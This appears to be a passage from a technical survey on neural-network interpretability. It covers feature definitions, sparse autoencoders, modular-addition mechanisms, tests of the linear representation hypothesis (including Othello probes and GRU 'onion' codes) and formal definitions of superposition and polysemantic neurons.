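Some cases are hard because several lists of features fit the same network. For example, a network might receive pictures of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs, and have to name the type of object. One of its layers has two neurons, and the network's weights are set by hand so that one neuron has the value 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the other has the value 1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. The obvious list of features for this layer is colour and shape.

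But the next layer must produce four scores, one for each type of object. It can compute the score for "red cube" as the reading along (1, 1), which is 2 for a red cube, 0 for a red egg or a blue cube, and −2 for a blue egg. Each of the other types has its own direction, such as (1, −1) for red eggs. One could therefore say that the layer has four features. The next layer reads each of these directions, and adding one to an activation makes the network more likely to give the corresponding answer. If a researcher only tests the network on twenty pictures, a list of those pictures with their answers also describes its behaviour perfectly.

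An SAE would tend to find the four types here, even though the network's designer thought in terms of two properties. An SAE's latents usually can't take negative values, so a dictionary of properties needs separate latents for red, blue, cube and egg. It rebuilds the activation for a red cube, (1, 1), as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), so the latent values add up to 2. A dictionary of types rebuilds it from a single latent with a direction of length 1, about (0.71, 0.71), and a value of about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four latents and rebuild the activations exactly, but SAE training penalises larger totals, so it favours the types. If the pictures also differed in other ways, such as how furry the objects were, a larger dictionary could reduce the penalty further by using one latent per picture.

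Elhage and colleagues discuss a similar example from neuroscience, in which a group of neurons must represent four shapes in four colours. Sixteen neurons could respond to one combination each, eight could respond to one shape or one colour each, or four could encode the sixteen combinations in binary. A researcher could tell these three networks apart by recording from the neurons, whereas the descriptions in the eggs and cubes example apply to the same network.

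The descriptions nevertheless lead to different expectations about new cases. If colour is a feature in its own right, a change to the activation that turns red eggs into blue eggs should also turn red cubes into blue cubes. The description in terms of four types gives no reason to expect this, and a list of twenty pictures gives no basis for predicting anything about the next one. In the network above, the change does have this effect on cubes, which is a reason to prefer the description in terms of colour and shape for predicting behaviour on new pictures.

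### Modular addition

If researchers can identify true primitives anywhere, it should be in small networks trained on simple arithmetic. The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 7 + 8 is 3. The network receives two numbers and must output their modular sum. Researchers have given at least three successive accounts of how it does this.

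Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, review the earlier accounts. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer places each number on a circle and represents it by the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

Here k is a constant that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The right-hand side contains products, so the researchers concluded that the MLP multiplies cosines and sines. They checked this by running the MLP on every possible input, which established what it computes but not how.

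ReLUs cannot multiply two inputs directly. A later hypothesis was that the primitives are squares, which groups of ReLUs approximate with straight segments, and that the MLP combines two squares into a product using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

Yip and colleagues then arrived at a third description, working with a variant of the transformer whose attention weights are constant. Each neuron in its MLP has one main frequency k and an angle φ of its own. For each possible answer c, the neurons with the same frequency together approximate an integral:

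∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, from −π to π, and the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve, and no neuron has to compute a square or a product of cosines. In the most closely studied network, the rectangles' total area differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%.

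Comparing the two accounts on outputs alone would have been misleading, because the formula for the mechanism Yip and colleagues identified explained 86% of the variance in the network's output scores, while the formula from the earlier account explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to weaker secondary frequencies in the same neurons, which compensate when the main mechanism gives a weak signal.

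*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as narrowing down the possible answers. Each neuron is active only when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers, and neurons with different frequencies together single out the correct one. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For instance, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the neurons as noisy voters whose errors cancel out.

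Most of these accounts are compatible. Multiplication describes the MLP's result, the integral describes how ReLUs could produce it, and McCracken and colleagues offer their algorithm as a template that several mechanisms share. But the accounts imply different lists of primitives, which might be products, squares, rectangles, groups of candidate answers or votes. The networks of Yip and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so there are only 3,481 possible input pairs, and the researchers could inspect every weight. If "the primitives of the algorithm" doesn't identify a single list even for networks this simple, it is unlikely to do so for a language model.

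A claim about primitives can still be false, at least in a network small enough for researchers to work out what the claim predicts. Some researchers had proposed that certain of these networks add the two angles before the MLP, a mechanism known as the Clock. If so, the activations for each frequency should lie on a circle, and pairs with the same sum should share a point. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a network previously classified as a Clock and found a filled disc instead. A pair's position on the disc depends on the difference between the numbers as well as their sum, as it would if the network simply added the two points on the circle as vectors. After checking many more networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

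### One meaning per variable

Much work on features also assumes monosemanticity, which means that every variable a network represents has a single meaning that a person can grasp. People often confuse this assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, but either can be true without the other. A network could represent a loop counter as a direction, even if the counter has no meaning that a person could grasp from inputs and outputs. A network could also represent only familiar concepts without storing all of them as directions. For example, it could encode "this text is French" by making exactly one of two neurons active. As the example of tense and question form showed, no direction can pick out that pattern.

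Researchers have found many directions with meanings that people can recognise, which supports the weak form of both claims, that some variables are directions and that some have a clear meaning. A latent that nobody can interpret is harder to draw conclusions from. The SAE may have imposed a direction where the network doesn't use one, or the direction may be a real variable that means nothing to people. Researchers who rate latents by the inputs that activate them most can't distinguish these explanations, because they would give a low rating in both cases.

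The difference matters for the plan to make a model safe by listing its features. If every variable were a direction but some had no human meaning, a complete list would contain entries that nobody could check for danger. Researchers would have to work out what those variables do from their connections to the rest of the network.

It is also unclear what counts as a single meaning. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if interventions on it affect behaviour related to both. A neuron that responds to all dogs fits this definition, because greyhounds and poodles are distinct concepts that both activate it, and changing it would affect what the model does with either. Yet most people would say that the neuron simply means "dog". Elsewhere in their survey, they write of concepts that appear unrelated from a human perspective.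 By that criterion the dog neuron is not polysemantic, but the number of meanings then depends on which concepts people consider related. The meaning of a unit may also vary with its context. A latent could mark plural nouns in one grammatical task, while most of the text that activates it across a large dataset has something much more specific in common.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

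One response to these difficulties is to stop looking for a single correct definition and treat features as lying on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from memorised cases (such as the twenty pictures of eggs and cubes), through classes of inputs that the network treats alike (such as the four types of object), to the primitives of the algorithm (such as colour and shape). Which part of the spectrum to study then depends on what the researcher wants to know.

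Each part of the spectrum has its uses. A language model that knows celebrities' birthdays has probably memorised them one by one, and since no rule connects the dates, a list of separate facts may be the best description. Classes of inputs are useful for testing. Software engineers often group the inputs that a program should handle in the same way and test a few from each group. Similarly, if a network's internal activity is similar for all red cubes, a researcher can check a few instead of thousands. Primitives matter most for predicting behaviour in situations unlike any tested so far, because a description by cases may generalise differently from the network.

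Yip and colleagues measure how far a description goes beyond a list of cases by how much computation it takes to verify what the MLP does, given the description. Running the MLP on every input is always a valid check, but it requires no understanding of how the MLP works. Using the integral, they could bound the error for all inputs in time proportional to the number of weights. The bounds ranged from 48% to 70%, well above the actual error of 3% to 5% but below 100%, at which a bound would be worthless. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to what they still don't understand about how the network carries out the integration.

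Critics could object that a view that allows every definition of "feature" rules nothing out, and no experiment could refute it as advice about how to use a word. But the view rests on an empirical expectation that no single set of features will be best for every purpose. If one set turned out to be best for detecting properties, steering and predicting behaviour on new inputs, there would be little reason to keep several definitions. The evidence so far supports this expectation. Bajwa and Poesio, for instance, found that the best direction for detecting deception in a model was not the best one for steering it.

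Specific claims remain testable as long as researchers say which kind of feature they mean. A claim that a network treats all red cubes alike is false if some red cubes produce very different internal activity. A claim that it has memorised each birthday separately would be undermined if changing one birthday inside the model regularly changed others. But researchers may switch to a different kind of feature to avoid a failed prediction. If an intervention that turns red eggs blue has no effect on red cubes, a researcher who had called colour a primitive could reply that the features were "red egg" and "red cube" all along, but that would be a new claim that needs its own test.

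Whether all features are directions depends on the definition of "feature". The claim is true by construction if features are SAE latents, and false if they are arbitrary functions of the input. If features are the primitives of a network's algorithm, researchers have to examine the network to find out whether the claim is true.

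## The linear representation hypothesis as a testable statement

Even researchers who agree on what counts as a feature may mean different things when they say that a network represents one linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted the papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" and found 5 up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of the papers it reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method such as probing, steering or SAEs, and don't test it.

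### Four meanings of "linear"

In the oldest sense, a relation such as gender is linear if its displacement, the difference between the vectors of paired words, is roughly the same for every pair, as in the "king" and "queen" example. The results of such tests depend heavily on which word pairs are used. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues, the GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

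Some researchers call a feature linear if a linear probe can predict it from the network's activations, or if steering the activations along a direction changes the network's behaviour as though the feature had changed.

The remaining meaning is that an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis this way in 2022. Olah, a coauthor, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that they had confused two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger instance of a feature is the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

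Olah thought the second claim mattered much more. Most methods still work with little change if some features need a plane instead of a line, as the days of the week seem to, but if features do not add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider even how to interpret a network's weights. Olah also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's strength, up to some noise, but was unsure how to formalise this and expected the definitions to change.

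### Changing the coordinates

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that these meanings are different hypotheses because they concern different kinds of mathematical object. Changing the coordinates used to describe the activations reveals the difference.

Whether a probe and a steering vector point in the same direction depends on the units used to record activations. Suppose a researcher records the first neuron of a two-neuron layer in units half as large, so that its values double and the activation (2, 1) becomes (4, 1). A steering vector is a displacement between activations, so its first value doubles too, and (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8). The probe (0.6, 0.8) gave a reading of 2 on the old activation, and it must become (0.3, 0.8) to give 2 on the new one. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the probe, which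 is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, drops from 1 to 0.81.

Yao and colleagues want researchers to specify which changes of coordinates would leave their claim true. They describe these changes as groups, which are sets of transformations that one can combine and undo:

- The largest group they consider allows any invertible stretching, rotation and shift. The claim that all the displacements in a set of word pairs are equal survives all of these, and so does the claim that some linear probe with a threshold separates two classes.
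- A smaller group allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, which preserve angles. A claim about cosine similarity needs this restriction.
- The smallest group also excludes scaling, so it preserves lengths. A claim that adding a vector of length 5 makes a model refuse needs a fixed length, and so does standard SAE training, which minimises a squared distance.

Researchers can't always choose the group freely. An attention layer compares vectors called queries and keys by taking their dot products. In the simplest kind of attention, applying any invertible transformation to the keys and compensating in the queries leaves every output unchanged. The angle between two keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, and it can differ between networks that compute the same function.

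Some analyses change their assumptions partway through. The researchers who studied the refusal direction added their vector at its full length in one experiment. In another, they removed everything along the vector's direction, so its length didn't matter. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but say that neither establishes that there is a single refusal direction.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network's angles are facts about that network, since it has one particular set of weights. But a researcher who wants to generalize beyond that network must show that the angles recur in other training runs.

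### Strong, weak and causal forms

The hypothesis also needs a scope. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form from a strong form. In the weak form, directions represent "some or many" of the features a network uses. In the strong form, they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" these features. Smith thought considerable evidence supported the weak form and the strong form was much more speculative.

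A single counterexample would refute the claim that all features have directions. With the words in brackets included, a critic must show that a substantial share of features lack directions, and nobody can calculate that share without a list of the features.

No counterexample can refute the weak form because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues point out, its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". The weak form hardly needs defending, though, because researchers have found many features that are directions. They are wrong to cite it to justify using a linear method on an untested feature, since knowing that some features are directions gives no reason to think that this one is.

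Smith later became more confident and wrote that a better title for the essay would have been that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. The main reason was a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good argument against treating a catalogue of meaningful features as a full explanation of a network. It is weaker against the strong linear form alone, since a network could store every variable as a direction even if the list of directions did not explain how it computes those variables. Smith found the linear form more defensible but remained sceptical of it.

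The form that Lee, Canby and colleagues call causal comes from Park, Choe and Veitch, who studied pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They asked whether the differences for all such pairs lie along one direction, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They proved that these three notions coincide under a suitable inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that determines lengths and angles. Converting a probe into a steering vector also requires such a rule.

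The causal form can turn out false for a given concept, but it covers only some of what people call features because it requires pairs of opposites. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, has no opposite. Some of the evidence for the causal form came from finding perpendicular directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language. Other researchers later observed that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so this result is little evidence of what the network has learned.

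### A definition with every part fixed

Lee, Canby and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one feature at a time. Each claim must specify:

- the model;
- the layer, and the place in it where the researcher reads the activation;
- the feature, as a function y that gives the correct value for every input;
- the distribution D from which the inputs come;
- a loss, which scores the errors, and a tolerance ε, the largest average loss that still counts as success.

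The researcher must also say whether the claim concerns the formation of a representation or its use. If a(x) is the activation for an input x, the claim about formation is that there are some W and b for which

average of loss(W a(x) + b, y(x)) over inputs x from D ≤ ε

Here W is a set of one or more directions and b a set of constants. A claim about use requires the claim about formation to be true. It also requires that a specified intervention on the activation change the model's output in the way a change in the feature should. The definition gives no tolerance for this second requirement, and deciding what counts as the right change is also difficult. A linear probe can support only the claim about formation.

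Suppose a small model reads weather reports and recommends clothes. In its fifth layer, the activation at the last token consists of two numbers. The first is the temperature in degrees Celsius divided by 10, and the second is 1 if it is raining and 0 if not. A researcher claims that this layer linearly represents whether the weather is mild, meaning between 15 and 25 degrees. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the tolerance is 5%. The inputs are 1,000 reports from a whole year: 300 for days at 5 degrees, 400 for days at 20 and 300 for days at 35. Half the reports in each group are for rainy days.

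The first number is 0.5 on cold days, 2 on mild days and 3.5 on hot days. Whether or not it rains, mild days lie between the other two, so any threshold that separates mild days from cold days puts hot days on the same side as mild days. The best possible probe therefore gets 300 reports wrong. Its loss is 30%, so the claim is false.

Now suppose the reports come only from winter, with 600 cold days and 400 mild ones. A threshold of 1.25 on the first number classifies every report correctly, so the same claim about the same layer is true. With these three temperatures, it stays true as long as hot days are at most 5% of the reports.

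Changing the feature can also reverse the result. To distinguish cold, mild and hot over the whole year, the probe computes three scores and picks the highest. If t is the first number, the scores 1.25 − t for cold, 0 for mild and t − 2.75 for hot always give the right answer. The layer thus linearly represents the three-way property but not the two-way one, even though the three-way property determines the two-way one.

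A tolerance of 40% would also make the claim true of any layer, because always answering "not mild" is wrong about only 40% of the reports from the whole year. A claim about formation is harder to refute in a real network than in this example, because the claim is only that suitable values of W and b exist. If the loss is the squared error, ordinary regression finds the best values for a given sample, and a poor fit refutes the claim for that sample. But if the loss counts mistakes, a probe may fail only because its training missed a better direction.

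### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known reversal of this kind concerns Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the preceding moves, with no description of the board. Nonlinear probes could recover from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. At the time, this suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

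In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes on the same eight-layer model to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest point measured | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
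| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The two kinds of linear probe differ because black and white swap roles at every turn. On odd moves "mine" means black, and on even moves it means white. A disc's colour therefore depends on the combination of its owner and the turn, just as the earlier example depended on exactly one of two properties being present. If a layer stores owner and turn along separate directions and nothing else, no linear probe can recover the colour. If the inputs included only odd moves, "black" and "mine" would be the same property, and a linear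 probe for colour should do about as well as one for ownership.

The claim about black and white is still false for this model at a tolerance of 5%, despite the success with mine and yours. But relabeling the board led to a new prediction, so it was more than a way to save the hypothesis. If the model uses the directions for mine and yours, adding them to its activations should change which moves it predicts are legal. Nanda and colleagues tested this by using the directions to flip a disc's owner and comparing the model's moves with those legal on the altered board. The model made 2.72 errors on average without the intervention and 0.10 with it, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated method from the original study.

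Even the successful claim depends on the data, since the probes became less accurate towards the end of the game, when the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues also warn that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. For example, a network that calculates gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of a distance, because gravity depends on that square. The neuron represents the squared distance linearly and the distance nonlinearly. Fixing the function y in advance turns this into two separate claims, but does not show which quantity is the more natural feature.

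### Onion-shaped codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case that no one has yet redescribed in this way. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and store everything they remember in a single activation. The task was to memorise up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks with 48 to 1,024 neurons learned to do this, the smallest with 95% accuracy.

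The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. They tested this with activation patching, swapping candidate subspaces between two sequences. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. These failed in the two smallest networks, where the researchers noticed that the amount of each new token entering the network's memory gradually decreased. This suggested that the network stores a token along the same direction at every position and marks the position by the vector's size. They tested this by subtracting a scaled vector for the old token and adding one for the new. The table gives each intervention's success rate by network size.

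| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled token vectors | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Suppose, as a small example of such a code, that token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the directions are scaled by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 at the three positions. The sequence A, B, A becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1). The largest component is in A's direction, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), whose largest component is in B's direction, so the network outputs B next, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

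In this example, a linear probe can read the first token, which is A whenever the first number is above 0.5, but not the second. All eight possible sequences lie on one line, and along it the second token is A for two sequences, B for two, A for two, then B for two. Any threshold misclassifies at least two of the eight, so a linear representation claim about the second token with a tolerance of 5% is false. The code also meets only half of Olah's definition, because tokens combine by addition, but multiplying a token's vector by 0.1 moves the token to the next position instead of making it weaker.

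This refutes the strong form if "all" is taken literally, since a network can't repeat a sequence without using the token at each position. It provides little evidence about how common such codes are, because larger networks had a separate subspace for each position and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. The code also works only if the network needs the tokens in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models may also be under pressure to compress, because they handle an enormous number of features in a comparatively small activation.

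### Training frequency

Counterexamples show that some features are not linear but not which ones to expect. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a rule that predicts this. They studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", which consist of a subject, a relation and an object. For each of about two dozen relations, they tried to replace everything the model does between the subject's activation s in a middle layer and the final activation o that produces the object with a single linear map:

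o ≈ W s + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples of the relation. If the map is good, one can use it to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" instead. They scored each relation by the proportion of such edits that worked.

The scores correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, the smallest of the three language models. In versions of the two OLMo models saved during training, relations above the threshold scored highly even early on. How often a pair appears together therefore seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

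Stars and their constellations were an exception to the usual link between knowing facts and representing them linearly. These pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. The model evidently retrieves these facts in a way that the linear map does not capture.

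Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the pattern carries over between models. Using OLMo-7B, they trained a program to estimate how often a name appears in the training data from the quality of the linear maps. On GPT-J, its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the truth 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy. It did badly on constellations, estimating 974,550 appearances of Boötes when the true number was 2,817. These results are correlations. To show that frequency causes linearity, researchers would have to train models after deliberately changing how often the pairs appear in the data.

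### Proofs about the last layer

There are also mathematical arguments for linear representations, but they apply to a different part of the network. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from its last activation a(x) and an output vector u for each token. The score for "queen" is the reading of a(x) along u(queen), and the model converts these scores into probabilities in such a way that

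log [P(queen) / P(king)] = a(x) · (u(queen) − u(king))

The model's preference for "queen" over "king", measured in log-odds, is the dot product of the last activation with a fixed direction, so it is linear in that activation for every input. No experiment could refute this, because it follows from how the model calculates probabilities. There are also theoretical arguments that the usual training objective encourages different word pairs for the same concept to share a direction.

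These arguments don't cover earlier layers, whose activations still have to pass through nonlinear steps. Yet Lee, Canby and colleagues find that the experimental evidence is strongest in the middle of the network. In one study they cite of six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, probing and steering worked best at the fifteenth of 28 layers. The nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch, so researchers who probe a middle layer can't yet use the proofs as a justification.

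### From single claims to general ones

A claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset may seem too narrow to be a theory. Lee, Canby and colleagues acknowledge that there are endlessly many fine-grained features, and that new models with new activation spaces keep replacing the ones researchers have studied. In physics, they note, the universe stays the same while people collect evidence. If every combination of model, layer, feature and dataset needed its own test, the results would form a catalogue that is always out of date.

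But a claim can specify all these parts and still cover many cases if it applies to every member of a stated class. Building on the results of Merullo and colleagues, someone might claim that in language models with at least six billion parameters, 95% of factual relations whose pairs appear together more than 2,000 times in training have a linear map with a score of at least 0.9. Researchers could test this on relations and models nobody has examined. If only 80 of 100 randomly chosen relations passed, the claim would almost certainly be false.

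Researchers must be able to identify the class without first running the test. For example, they can count how often two names appear together before they train any probes. A class such as "features that the network represents cleanly" would let them exclude every failure afterwards, as the weak form does. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds have not yet passed such a test. They come from three models and one set of relations, and the researchers say that three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size.

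The strong form is also a claim about a class, in this case every feature of every network. The small GRUs refute the claim that all features are directions. To test the claim that the vast majority are, researchers would need to draw a fair sample of a network's features and count how many are directions, but nobody knows how to draw such a sample. Sampling an SAE's latents would not help, because those have directions by construction.

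## What superposition means and how it could be shown absent

Claims about superposition build on the linear representation hypothesis because they concern features that have directions. The usual claim is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This has little content by itself, since anyone can draw a thousand directions in a plane. It becomes testable once researchers also specify how accurately the features' values can be read back from the activation.

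### Overlap and recovery

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition with two conditions. It assumes the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis, with a direction w and a value f for each feature:

activation = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A set of these features is in superposition if it meets both conditions:

- Overlap: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
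- Recovery: a single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set from the activation, with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

R² compares the decoder's errors with how much the feature itself varies:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature)

A perfect decoder has an R² of 1, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average value has an R² of 0. The researcher chooses the tolerance ε. If ε is 0.1, the decoder needs an R² of at least 0.9 for every feature. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach this threshold, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

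Either condition can fail. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others does not meet the overlap condition. The recovery condition is harder to refute, because a poor result with one decoder doesn't rule out a better result with another. But sometimes no decoder can succeed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses three features whose directions lie 120° apart in a plane. If all three are present with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when all three are absent. If the data contained only these two cases, no decoder could recover anything.

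Nearly every set of features would meet the overlap condition if it were taken literally, because two directions in a trained network are almost never exactly perpendicular. To make the condition a real test, a researcher has to set a minimum overlap, such as a cosine similarity of at least 0.1.

The definition also allows superposition in a set with no more features than dimensions. Suppose a two-neuron layer stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap, but a linear decoder can still recover both exactly. It divides the second neuron's value by 0.8 to get the second feature, and subtracts 0.75 times the second neuron's value from the first neuron's to get the first feature. Shi and colleagues therefore add the packing degree, the largest number of features that meet both conditions divided by the number of dimensions. Only a packing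 degree above 1 means that the layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

### Two rare features in one dimension

The smallest layer that can do this has one dimension. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores them along the directions 1 and −1, so its activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The dot product of the directions is −1, which meets the overlap condition. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

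| Features present | Activation | Readings | Share of inputs, p = 0.05 | Share of inputs, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 90.25% | 64% |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 and 0 | 4.75% | 16% |
| Only the second | −1 | 0 and 1 | 4.75% | 16% |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 (wrong) | 0.25% | 4% |

The decoder makes a mistake only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

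R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.05 this gives 0.947. At a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are therefore in superposition.

For p = 0.2, the ReLU decoder reaches an R² of only 0.75. The claim is false only if no other decoder reaches 0.9. The only ambiguous activation is 0, where the best guess is the feature's average value over all inputs that produce a 0. Guessing this average raises R² to about 0.765, which is still below 0.9, so the claim is false. At this tolerance, the claim holds only for p below about 0.09.

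No linear decoder scores above 0.5, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. The features are therefore in nonlinear superposition at p = 0.05. A researcher who used only linear probes might conclude from the two mediocre scores that the layer barely represents either feature.

The result also depends on how often the features occur together. The ReLU decoder would be perfect if they never did, but if they always did, the activation would always be 0 and the layer would retain nothing. The same weights can therefore hold features in superposition on one dataset but not on another.

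### A network with known features

To apply the definition to realistic data, Prieto and colleagues built networks whose features they knew in advance. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder compressed each input into a much smaller layer and rebuilt it with a ReLU. The features are the words, and the weights give their directions.

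The names of the months were in linear superposition. No two months had perpendicular directions, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then classified the whole vocabulary in a network with 800 dimensions, using a tolerance of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition, and the remaining 5,405 were in neither group. The 4,595 words in superposition far outnumber the 800 dimensions, but the tolerance is so generous that even the linear decoder in the one-dimensional example would pass.

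Interference in these networks sometimes improved reconstruction. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 in ordinary text, but close to zero when the word was the only one in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Words that often occur together had directions that reinforce each other, and the ReLU suppressed most of the false positives when the related words appeared without "Beatles". Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features merge into one in some of their small networks.

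One weakness of the recovery condition is that a decoder can meet the tolerance partly by predicting a word from the words that usually appear with it, even if the layer stores little about the word itself. To rule this out, a researcher would also have to test inputs in which the word appears without those other words.

Prieto and colleagues also produced a case in which superposition disappears. They trained networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations form a cycle. When a network had fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the feature directions in a circle. With six to ten, it placed features in opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example. With twelve, the directions became perpendicular as reconstruction approached perfection, so they no longer met the overlap condition.

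The shape that feature directions form is weaker evidence of superposition than the two conditions are. The months lie on a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Correlation doesn't explain the circles in networks trained on modular addition, because no two numbers in Prieto and colleagues' version of the task are correlated. Those circles come from two features, a cosine and a sine, and a layer with many dimensions has room for both without superposition. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches how often the features occur together before attributing it to superposition.

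### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but because the definition concerns directions, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a two-neuron layer stores two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's value now depends on both features, which makes the neurons polysemantic. But the directions are still orthogonal, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features are not in superposition, and rotating the activations back would recover them exactly.

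Chance can also make neurons polysemantic. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper from 2024, describes how this can happen even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random weights at the start of training may make one neuron the best match for two unrelated features. If training rewards having few neurons active at once, it strengthens both matches, and the neuron ends up responding to both features.

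With n features and m neurons, any two features start out closest to the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 256 features and 4,096 neurons should give about eight such collisions. About half should last, because a collision lasts when one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. Experiments with small autoencoders agreed with this estimate, but no two features ever occurred in the same input. Such pairs might well separate if features occurred together more often.

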